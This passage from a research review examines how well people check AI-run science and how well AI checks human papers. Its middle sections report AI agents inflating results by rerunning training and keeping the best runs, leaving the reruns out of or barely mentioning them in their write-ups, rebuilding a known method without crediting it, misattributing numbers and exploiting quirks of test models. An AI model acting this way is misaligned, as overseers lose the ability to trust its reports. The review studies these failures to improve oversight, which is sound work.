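This is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if (1 − a)r is greater than as. Suppose a checker corrects 60 per cent of the AI's errors. If the AI is right 73 per cent of the time, the checker can spoil up to 22 per cent of its correct answers before accuracy falls below the AI's own. If the AI is right 97 per cent of the time, the limit is below 2 per cent.

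The same authors' self-updating successor, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI and shares almost none of its studies with the earlier work. Its run of 26 October 2026 drew on 420 papers. The results are similar, as the average values of *g* and their 95 per cent confidence intervals show:

| Combination compared with | Experiments from 2020 to 2023 | Generative AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
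| People alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The newer data give no sign that the losses are fading, although earlier studies had suggested they were. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

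*AutoAnalysis* estimates the loss from fewer studies than its size suggests, since only 171 of its 1,955 results, from 54 experiments, include a score for the AI alone. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the loss from 0.35 to 0.20, though it remains statistically significant. Gains over people alone were also larger in smaller experiments, so the estimated benefit of 0.53 may be somewhat too high.

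*AutoAnalysis* offers some support for assigning work task by task. People and AI did better together when they divided a job than when they did not. The earlier meta-analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show an effect. The newer result is only an association, and the authors tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. They also found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants, which fits Ziadeh and Knoche's explanation.

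A laboratory can't apply these averages directly. An experimenter can score the person and the AI and see which did better, but a laboratory has to decide beforehand, often for a question that nobody has answered yet. Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis also asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. For tasks that involved creating something, the average gain was 0.19, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Most scientific work is closer to creating something, though approving or rejecting a finished result is closer to choosing from fixed options.

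The results do count against a common argument for human-in-the-loop research, that a person's approval can only make an AI's output more accurate. This is most likely to be true where the person is better at the task than the AI. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the AI systems it covers are probably well behind current models. As models overtake people at more tasks, human-checked output will more often be less accurate than the AI's output alone. Checking may still be worthwhile for the reasons Heidari and Mohseni give, but the case for it would then depend more on those reasons.

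### Who should answer first?

People work badly with a good AI partly because they accept some of its wrong answers and reject some of its right ones. Having them commit to an answer before they see the AI's may help.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions along with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's conclusions, and could then revise it. The researchers took the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the correct answer.

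When the AI marked a finding as present, radiologists who saw its output at once agreed 71 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for those who first gave their own answer. The difference came mostly from findings that were not life-threatening, perhaps because the radiologists took more care over the dangerous ones.

The AI's overall accuracy was 94 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for the radiologists who saw its output immediately and 90 per cent for those who gave their own answer first. These figures are less informative than the error rates because only about 7 per cent of the findings were present. Someone who marked every finding absent would have scored 93 per cent, more than either group, while missing every illness. The AI missed 18 per cent of the findings that were present, and the two groups missed 16 and 17 per cent. The radiologists' extra errors were mainly false alarms,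 as only 42 and 39 per cent of the findings they reported were real, compared with 52 per cent for the AI.

For findings on which radiologists usually agree, Fogliato and colleagues also separated the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong:

| | Saw the AI at once | Answered first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

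If these differences are real, answering first lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points when the AI is right and raises it by 4 when the AI is wrong. It therefore raises average accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. That threshold is imprecise because there were so few participants. It is safer to conclude that answering first helps most with an unreliable AI and may lower average accuracy with a good one. A laboratory with a good AI might still prefer that people answer first if the AI's rare errors were much more damaging than the extra human errors.

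Requiring a first answer did not take longer, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Those who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 decisions after seeing the AI's conclusions, or about 5 per cent of the cases in which they disagreed with it. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion about a disagreement, and they rated the AI as less useful.

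This reluctance is a problem for AI-in-the-loop research, where people always answer first. In the earlier ethics committee example, a separate AI check cut the share of missed problems from 20 per cent to 6, assuming the reviewers acted on everything the AI found. If they accepted only 5 per cent of its additions, they would still miss more than 19 per cent of the problems. The radiologists had some reason to resist, since about half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms.

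Other research on the order of judgements has found a similar result. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a 312-person experiment on anchoring, the pull of a number on later estimates. People who saw the number before the relevant information gave estimates that were, on average, 51 per cent of the way from that number to the true value, compared with 68 per cent for people who saw it afterwards. The number did not come from an AI, so the experiment supports only the general mechanism.

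*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) summarises earlier studies in which people who answered before seeing the AI's advice relied less on it when it was wrong, but experts also made less use of advice that was better than their own judgement. People who saw the AI's answer first were faster and more confident. Ziadeh and Knoche are more favourable to answering first, citing studies in which people who formed a hypothesis before consulting an AI used it more appropriately and decided more accurately.

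Answering first is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts a quick judgement and makes people think. Another is hiding the AI's answer until the user asks for it. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that such devices reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. But they also made people trust and like the system less, and they mostly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which the devices that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating.

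Scientists may enjoy demanding mental work more than most people, but few enjoy data extraction. Answering before seeing the AI's output would also add more work here than in radiology. A radiologist has to look at the X-ray in either order, but a reviewer who extracts every item first loses most of the 41 minutes that AI assistance saved. The crowdworkers in *Bias in the Loop* did worst on work that needed interpretation, so a team could have reviewers answer first only for the few items of that kind, such as which group of patients a result covers, and verify the rest from the AI's output.

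## What human review caught and missed in AI-run research

In real research, unlike in experiments on checking, nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong, so an error may be found during the work, in review, or long after publication. The best-known case of an error found late concerns an autonomous laboratory in California.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders with little human help. Software plans the recipes using calculations, published experiments and machine learning. Robots carry out the recipes, and the software interprets the results and changes any recipe that fails. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (*Nature*, November 2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

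This was two claims: that the laboratory had made its target compounds, and that they were new. The first depended on X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scatter off a powder and leave a pattern that reflects how its atoms are arranged. Matching a pattern to a compound takes judgement, because similar structures can leave similar patterns and a powder may contain several compounds at once.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the work in widely shared posts on X. He and another chemist, Leslie Schoop, reanalysed the results and found that none of the compounds was truly new, and that many of the supposed discoveries came from reinterpretation or errors of analysis (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026, *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*).

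*Nature* published an *Author Correction* in 2026, more than two years after the paper. In it, Szymanski and colleagues explain that they had meant the materials were new to their prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers assessed the results. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes and left four inconclusive. They dropped one further compound because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. The article's title now ends in "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

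The correction is much more favourable to the A-Lab than the critics were about whether its software identified compounds correctly. It upholds 90 per cent of the software's conclusions, and an inconclusive pattern doesn't mean that the software was wrong. But the correction concedes the criticism about novelty. The software had only selected compounds that were new to the platform, and the paper's writers and reviewers let this pass as a claim that the compounds were new to science. More accurate software would not have prevented that mistake, but a chemist who searched the literature for each compound might have.

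Da Silva and colleagues call the episode a cautionary tale, but later praise "Szymanski et al. (2023)", which appears to be the same paper, as a model of careful human validation in research using an autonomous laboratory. People did review the A-Lab's results before publication, so the case can illustrate either human oversight or its failure, depending on whether oversight is judged by the fact that people reviewed the results or by what they caught.

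### Objections that changed nothing

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set up a much tougher review. They gave an AI agent a central question from each of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' original authors to grade the results as conference submissions. One question was about controlling the personas that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for analysing tables receives data unlike the data it was built for.

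Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. Kirgis and colleagues recall that when NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Someone who has spent months on the same question can judge an answer in far more detail.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and rented processors for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed all but one of the technical problems they met. This impressed the original authors, who also found the agents' first hypotheses similar to their own early ideas. But they gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

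The agent working on tables tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours. It spent the remaining 110 hours arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap". An AI reviewer had made nearly the same objection in its last report on the paper, noting that the failure of six statistics did not show that none would work.

The agents could send their drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the faults that the human experts later found most serious. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither started over. During the six days, the agents both produced the work and made the decisions about it. The AI reviewer had no power to stop them, much like the reviewer who objected to the rat figures. A human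 supervisor who saw the third rejection might have told the agent to start again.

The AI reviews listed the worst faults among many trivial ones, and mostly recommended a "weak reject" for papers that the experts rejected outright. An outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its verdict too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

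AI checking did catch smaller errors. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subagent had invented or misreported a result. The lead agent, which had instructions to double-check, caught all five before the final draft.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the researchers who designed the test are known for doubting that runaway AI progress is near. They released the reviews and, for the paper that is now public, the agent's logs, so that others could disagree. They also repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, and saw much the same failures. Two papers is still a very small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models.

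### What the write-up left out

Nguyen could see what was wrong with the argument by reading it. Reviewers can't find some other faults by reading the paper, because it misreports what the agent did.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method that would beat Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). SDPO is a strong method, recently invented by humans, in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

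GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. The figure fell to 15 per cent when Epoch AI accounted for how much its method slowed training and excluded improvements that broke the spirit of the task. Owen and Bye report no improvement from Claude Fable 5, while Owen (2026), a longer report with the same title, puts its share of SDPO's gain at 2 per cent.

The models' own write-ups were more flattering. Both models had rerun nearly identical training and kept the best results, which makes a useless method look good because scores vary by chance. If the standard deviation is 1 point, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 points above the true score. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them in passing and only for some measures. The transcripts were much clearer. In them, Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for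 better checkpoints".

Someone who read only the write-ups would have had little chance of noticing the reruns. The researchers who read the transcripts found them, along with evidence that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such a model's research carefully, which removes part of the reason for using it.

Wrong numbers can also get into a paper with no sign of cheating. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 135 papers from a benchmark that gave nine AI agents the same 15 open problems in the computational and physical sciences. An LLM judge compared each paper with the agent's files and passed only 21 for integrity. The judge seldom recorded signs of outright cheating, such as results typed directly into the code. Far more often, it found that the paper did not match the work,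 for example by reporting 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues then traced individual numbers by hand in 18 of the papers. Of 211 numbers that reported a result, 53 lacked support. Six of these were missing from the agent's files. The other 47 were in the files, but the papers misstated what they referred to. One paper credited the proposed method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the method it was meant to beat. Another reported that a method increased computing work by a factor of 1.57, but in the files 1.57 was the number of seconds a step had taken.

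The researchers deliberately included many numbers that a program had already traced, so the 53 are not a fair sample. Estimates weighted to correct for this suggest that roughly a quarter to a third of the reported results lacked proper support, and that about four in five of those were misattributed. The researchers caution that this split may differ in other fields. A number missing from the files was not necessarily invented, since the agent may have calculated it without saving it.

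Misattributed numbers are hard to catch even for a reviewer who has the files, because a search of the files finds 87 to 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels beside it in the files. The program repeats the comparison with ten slightly different numbers and certifies the original only if it fits better than all of them.

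The program certified 85 numbers, of which 78 were sound. But it certified only about a third of all the sound numbers, so most of those it left uncertified were also sound. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence, accepted nearly all the sound numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. A team could let the program certify what it can and have people check the rest.

The people who labelled the numbers were sometimes inconsistent. One of them relabelled 20 numbers without seeing the original labels and changed five, all towards "wrong source", so the original labels had been too lenient. However, two annotators working separately on another sample agreed on 45 of 48.

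Checking only a few prominent numbers may make a paper seem more reliable than it is. The LLM judge rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers highly, but the program could certify only 14 per cent of their numbers, compared with 63 and 76 per cent for two OpenAI models. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge looked at the headline figures, which were correct, and missed less careful reporting elsewhere. They treat this as a hypothesis because they have labelled too few of that model's numbers.

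These findings support Nihar Shah's call for journals to audit the logs and code behind AI-generated research. None of the studies measures how much an audit would help, because none had two groups review the same papers, one with the logs and one without. Still, a reader who has only the paper cannot tell that 0.9992 came from the wrong row of a file.

Kirgis and colleagues report in their post *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that they spent over a hundred hours analysing their agents' logs. Journals could not ask unpaid reviewers to do that for every submission, but they could ask for a file that links each number to the run that produced it, which an agent could generate as it works. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that agents insert numbers directly from the result files instead of retyping them, which they think would prevent most of the errors they found.

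### Who deserves the credit?

An AI system can also misattribute ideas or fail to credit them. The invented citations in NeurIPS papers are the simplest example, because anyone can look up a reference. Unlike a reader of Sol's write-up, the reviewers had the evidence, but NeurIPS asks them to examine a paper's core arguments, not to verify every line.

A missing citation is harder to spot. Epoch AI repeated its test with GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not mention the method in its write-up. The researchers recognised it because they knew SDPO well and Astra had searched for "SDPO" in the code it was given. Someone who had never heard of SDPO might have credited Astra with a discovery.

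In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the system was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

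Mestre did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

Examining the enzymes can't settle the dispute over credit, because they would be the same whoever found them first. A full log of the search might show how much people steered it. The log would be less useful for tracing where an idea came from if the model had absorbed it in training, which Anthropic denies happened. Two teams can also find the same thing independently, as human scientists often have. As of early October nobody knew what the system does, so the dispute began before anyone could judge how important the finding was.

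The cases differ in who held each role and in when somebody raised the problem:

| Case | Producer | Checker | Decider | When the problem surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | AI and robots | Authors and journal reviewers | Authors and editors | After publication |
| Kirgis and colleagues | AI agents | AI reviewers, then the original authors | Agents during the work, original authors at the end | During the work, but the agents did not change course |
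| Epoch AI | AI agents | Epoch AI's researchers | Epoch AI's researchers | When the researchers read the transcripts |
| Papers studied by Alfaqeeh and colleagues | AI agents | LLM judge, then people | LLM judge | When the checkers compared papers with files |
| NeurIPS citations | Authors, apparently using LLMs | Peer reviewers | Conference | After acceptance |
| CRISPR-like enzymes | Claude agents, with disputed human guidance | Outside researchers, afterwards | Anthropic | After the announcement |

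Checkers read the agent's records in only two cases, and those were the only cases in which they found faults that were not visible in the paper. In the three cases where the problem surfaced later, the work had already been published, accepted or announced on less evidence.

### Which cases people hear about

A case report can show that a failure is possible and how it got past the people involved, but not how often it happens, because people are more likely to write about failures than ordinary successes. If 100 of 1,000 AI-run projects were seriously flawed, and people wrote about 20 per cent of the flawed projects and 1 per cent of the sound ones, there would be 20 published failures and 9 published successes. A reader of those reports would conclude that most projects fail, even though 90 per cent are sound.

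The bias can also favour successes. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many AI-written papers, announce the ones that reviewers accept and never mention the rest. Companies also choose which discoveries to announce, so the successes of Robin and Co-Scientist are no better a guide to how often AI-run research succeeds than the A-Lab's failure is.

Even the verdict on a single project can depend on when the account of it ends. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on using a weak model to train a stronger one. In seven days, two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability. The Claude agents closed 97 per cent in five more days, for about $18,000.

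Anthropic then tried the agents' best method on a larger model that it sells, and found no statistically significant improvement. The agents tended to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they worked with. Reviewers could not have learned from the logs that the method would fail on the larger model, because it had not yet been tested there.

No collection of cases includes the errors that nobody has noticed, and those errors matter most for judging human review. If reviewers catch nine errors and the tenth is never found, the reviewers will appear to have caught everything. If outsiders find the tenth and it becomes famous, the record may contain only that one, because few people publish the errors they corrected before submission.

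The cases also don't compare AI-run research with research done by people. Journals correct papers written by people too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a program recalculated published statistics and found an inconsistency in about half of the psychology papers it examined. So misreported numbers are a weak argument for having people do the research unless people misreport fewer.

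Studies that count every attempt are more informative. The benchmark behind *Beyond fabrication* graded all 135 papers, although its pass rate depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second LLM judge regrade 30 of the papers, it passed 12, compared with six for the first judge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents working alone succeed at the company's research tasks. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. It was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 35 per cent for launching them.

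A laboratory could measure its own reviewers in a similar way, by having someone with full access to the logs audit a random sample of the AI-run projects its reviewers approved. The sample would have to include projects that nobody had complained about, since that is where missed errors would be.

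## How well AI checks research done by people

Hosseini's call for AI to verify human science makes sense only if the AI finds a useful share of errors without raising too many false alarms. Researchers can test this by planting errors in papers and counting how many the AI reports.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker that runs the LLM GPT-5 twice on each paper. The first pass lists objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and tables that contradict the text. The second pass removes apparent false alarms and marks the mistakes that could change a result or mislead a reader. Both passes have instructions to ignore novelty, writing quality and the choice of experiments. Checking a paper costs less than $0.50.

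The checker examined 2,500 published papers from three leading venues for AI research. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one mistake in 99 per cent of papers. Most were minor, but in one paper a misuse of probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues examined all 316 flags the checker raised in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83.2 per cent) as real errors. To measure recall, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers, and the checker found 60 per cent of them. At these rates, in a set of papers with 100 real errors, the checker would find 60, miss 40 and raise about 12 false alarms.

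This example is only illustrative, because the two rates come from different sets of papers, neither of them typical. Bianchi and colleagues chose the 60 papers from those in which the checker had marked at least one mistake as substantive, so they may contain more errors than most. Precision tends to fall when there are fewer errors to find. The checker raised 53 false alarms in the 60 papers, or just under one each. If it raised false alarms at the same rate in papers with only one detectable error each, only about half its flags would be right. The people who confirmed the flags had also built the checker, and they planted the 90 mistakes in papers that members of the team had co-written. Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones.

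The checker can also suggest corrections. It proposed 207 corrections for 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those corrections were right, so it corrected 65.4 per cent of the mistakes. The paper's abstract gives this figure as 75.8 per cent, which is actually the share of proposed corrections that were right.

### Errors that undermine a paper

Many of the mistakes in that study were slips that did not affect a paper's conclusions. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested whether LLMs can find errors that invalidate a paper's main claims. They had two LLMs insert such errors into papers from ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and filtered out the trivial ones. This left 713 pairs of a paper and an inserted error. Five LLMs from 2025 then ranked the passages most likely to contain an error.

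GPT-5 did best, with the planted error in one of its first three passages in 19.2 per cent of cases and in one of its first ten in 39.1 per cent. Someone using the longer list would have to check ten passages in every paper, and in about six papers in ten none of those passages would contain the planted error.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, August 2026) reports worse results from an audit of two LLMs. They reviewed papers submitted to ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, including 55 with a total of 145 planted errors. The LLMs found 12.1 per cent of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2 per cent when also told to check claims against the results, tables and figures. They gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10, whereas human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for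 clear acceptances. When the LLMs received only the text of a paper, half their reviews described figures they had not seen.

Both models were older, downloadable by anyone, and well behind the leading models of August 2026, so the audit provides little evidence about what the best AI can do. It is more relevant to a journal that wants to run a cheap model on its own computers to keep submissions confidential.

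A more elaborate process can find more errors. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI produced a clearly labelled AI review of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), the system examined each paper in five stages, with the ability to run code and search the web, then criticised and revised its draft. In a separate test with 783 planted flaws, the system found 63.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for a single prompt. It found 76 per cent of the flaws in correctness but only 45 per cent of those in significance, which concern how a paper relates to earlier work and why it matters.

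### Checking proofs before a deadline

The most encouraging results come from Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), which comments on papers before their authors submit them. It reads proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, so, unlike software that checks formal proofs, it can be wrong about whether a step is valid.

*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) explains why running an LLM on the same paper many times is a poor way to find more errors. Suppose each run lists ten possible problems and has a 10 per cent chance of including the one critical error. Ten runs have a 65 per cent chance of finding it, but somebody has to read about 100 suggestions.

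PAT instead divides the paper into parts and spends more computing time on the difficult ones. Separate agents examine each part and can refer to the whole paper. A final agent combines their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to check whether the theorems and papers mentioned in the reports exist.

Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on 29 real errors in equations and proofs, from papers that later needed a correction or retraction. PAT found 26 of them (89.7 per cent), while a single call to the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 (55.2 per cent). With only 29 errors, PAT's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 74 to 96 per cent. Because the errors were already public, some might have been in the model's training data or turned up in PAT's web search. The test did not measure false alarms.

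| Checker | Errors to find | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues: GPT-5, two passes | 90 planted by the researchers | 60% |
| Xi and colleagues: GPT-5, ten guesses | 713 planted by LLMs to invalidate a main claim | 39% |
| Alharbi: two older models, told to verify | 145 planted with an LLM's help | 22% |
| Biswas and colleagues: AAAI's five-stage system | 783 planted by an LLM | 64% |
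| Jayaram and colleagues: PAT | 29 real errors in equations and proofs | 90% |

Because the errors differ between studies, comparisons within each study are more informative than a ranking of these percentages. PAT and the AAAI system each found over 20 percentage points more of the errors than a single prompt did, and a short instruction to verify nearly doubled the older models' detection rate. A conference that wants to know how well AI would check its papers therefore has to test the whole system it plans to use.

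Authors submitting to STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, tried an earlier version of PAT. It drafted a review and then criticised and corrected its own findings twice, according to *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026). Use was optional, and Woodruff promised in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that the programme committee would not see the reports. By the end, authors had opted in for more than 80 per cent of submitted papers, according to Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*. One author said that PAT had found an "embarrassingly simple bug" that the team had missed for months and that made the paper's proof entirely incorrect.

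Of the 124 authors who answered a survey, 11.6 per cent said PAT had found a significant gap in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. Only 55.8 per cent considered its comments mostly or entirely factual, yet 97 per cent would use it again. The false alarms were tolerable because the authors knew their own proofs well enough to dismiss them quickly, and finding a real error before the deadline could save the paper.

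When ICML offered its authors a broader version of PAT, 35.4 per cent of respondents whose papers had theoretical results reported significant theory gaps (NeurIPS, 2026), and 31 per cent of all ICML respondents said they had run new experiments because of the comments. The two surveys drew 857 responses, although PAT had reviewed more than 4,700 papers. Authors it had helped may have been more willing to answer.

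### AI as the second extractor

In a systematic review, an AI can check a person's data extraction by extracting the same data separately. Jensen, Danielsen and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-4o can serve as the second rater for data extraction*, had a 2024 model answer 22 questions about each of 11 trials of exercise to prevent falls. It answered 92.4 per cent correctly and gave false information in 5.2 per cent, most often when the trial report did not contain the requested information. The rest of the answers were incomplete. The 484 answers came from two sessions on the same 242 items, so they are less informative than answers to 484 different items would be.

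Jensen and colleagues conclude that the model can take the second reviewer's place, but their study did not test whether it can catch the first reviewer's errors, which is the second reviewer's job. The study compared the model's answers only with answers that two people had already agreed on.

For a rough estimate, suppose a person gets 11 of 100 items wrong, the rate for people working alone in the six reviews that Gartlehner and colleagues studied, and the model's errors are unrelated to the person's. The model would be right on about 10 of those 11 items, and the mismatch would expose the person's errors. It would also be wrong on about seven of the 89 items that the person got right. Somebody would have to settle about 17 disagreements, and the person would have been right in two-fifths of them. The model would expose fewer than 10 errors if people and models tend to make mistakes on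 the same badly reported trials.

### Does the check change anything?

The largest randomised trial of AI feedback to reviewers took place at ICLR 2025, where the AI checked reviews rather than papers. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, assigned 22,467 reviews to receive feedback and 22,364 to a control group. The feedback went only to the reviewer, who could ignore it. It flagged vague criticism and unprofessional remarks, and identified passages in the paper that answered a reviewer's question.

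Reviewers updated 26.6 per cent of the reviews that received feedback, against 9.4 per cent of the controls. The first figure leaves out 3,521 reviews that were assigned to the feedback group but received none, mostly because the AI judged them good enough. Even if reviewers updated none of these, the rate for the whole group would be 22.4 per cent, so the feedback led people to revise.

It is less clear how much the reviews improved. Two AI researchers preferred the revised version in 89 of 100 cases, without knowing which version was which. But Thakkar and colleagues drew those cases from reviews whose writers had adopted most of the AI's suggestions. In nearly all its feedback, the AI asked reviewers for clearer or more specific comments, which does not require finding anything wrong with the paper.

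The trial did not measure whether the conference made better decisions. The conference accepted 32.3 per cent of the papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8 per cent of the others, a difference that chance could explain. Even a clear difference would not have shown which papers deserved acceptance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), a randomised experiment with 31,020 preprints, has the same limitation. AI feedback made authors 12.55 per cent more likely to post a revision within a month, but a revision does not necessarily make a paper more correct.

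At AAAI, where the AI reviewed the papers themselves, 13.8 per cent of the committee members who responded said its review had changed their evaluation. Almost half thought it had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and a similar share thought it had missed points a person would have noticed.

Experts who rated individual criticisms also found that AI and human reviewers each had strengths. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, mostly from *Nature Communications*. The scientists judged 86.2 per cent of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct, compared with 92.3 per cent for the best human reviewer of each paper. But GPT-5.2's correct criticisms were more often important, and the scientists rated 60.0 per cent of all its criticisms as correct, significant and well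 supported, compared with 48.2 per cent for the best human.

Those percentages somewhat favor the AI because it could make at most five criticisms per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and included many small points. In total, the best human reviewers made about twice as many criticisms that met all three standards.

### What a clean report is worth

Reviewers who look only at what an AI flags may miss more serious errors than they would without it. Suppose 20 of 100 papers contain a serious error and reviewers working alone catch half of them, so that 10 get through. If the reviewers instead rely on a checker that finds 60 per cent of errors, at least eight get through. If the checker finds 39 per cent, as GPT-5 did in FLAWS, about 12 get through, compared with 10 when reviewers work alone.

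None of these studies measured how carefully people read a paper after an AI check found no problems, but the experiments on automation bias suggest that some would read it less carefully.

Jayaram and colleagues warn that using a tool such as PAT before submission may remove a paper's obvious problems and make it look stronger than it is, so that reviewers have to work harder to identify the good papers. Reviewers often treat small slips as a sign that a paper needs closer attention, so they may give a wrong proof less attention if the rest of the paper is tidy.

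### Writing for the checker

Authors who know an AI will evaluate their paper have a reason to tailor their writing to it. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. In another, criticisms of a paper's limitations sometimes weakened or disappeared after rewriting, even though the limitations remained.

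Some changes made to suit an AI reviewer are harmless, since clearer writing also helps human readers. But it is hard to tell whether a paper has improved or only scores better with the AI. On *AiraXiv* (2026), a publishing platform where AI reviews papers within hours, resubmitted papers generally earned higher AI scores than first versions. The platform's developers take this as evidence that authors used the feedback to refine their work, but scores would also rise if authors had learned what raises them. Experts who had not seen the AI's reports could test the two explanations by comparing the versions.

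A list of specific errors is harder to exploit than a score, because an author can check whether each error is real. But an author in a hurry may reword a passage until the AI stops flagging it.

### Checkers that miss the same things

Kim and colleagues also paired criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. When both reviewers were AI, about 21 per cent of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3 per cent when both were human. The AI reviewers used models from three different companies, so using another company's model does not guarantee an independent opinion.

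A single AI reviewer added variety to a human panel. It raised 27 per cent of the points a given human reviewer had made, about as many as a second human did (26 per cent). About a quarter of the AI's criticisms were ones no human had raised. Adding a second or third AI helps less, as three together covered only 46 per cent of the human reviewers' points.

AI can be useful for checking research done by people because their mistakes are likely to differ from its own. This advantage shrinks when an AI has also done the research, because a model that makes a false statement when writing a paper will probably miss the same error when reviewing one. Wang and colleagues describe a test in which LLM reviewers favourably assessed AI-written papers that reported experiments nobody had run. They also describe an experiment by Dycke and Gurevych, who edited 133 papers so that the evidence no longer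 supported the conclusions. These edits changed the AI reviewers' scores no more than superficial edits did.

The overlap between reviewers' comments is only indirect evidence of what they miss. A direct test would be to plant errors in papers written by one model and compare how many that model, a different model and a person each find.

The AI checker PAT has spread from STOC to ICML and NeurIPS, and ICLR has also made it available to authors. If it consistently misses a certain kind of error, authors across much of computer science will be falsely reassured that their papers are free of it.

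### Who says what counts as an error?

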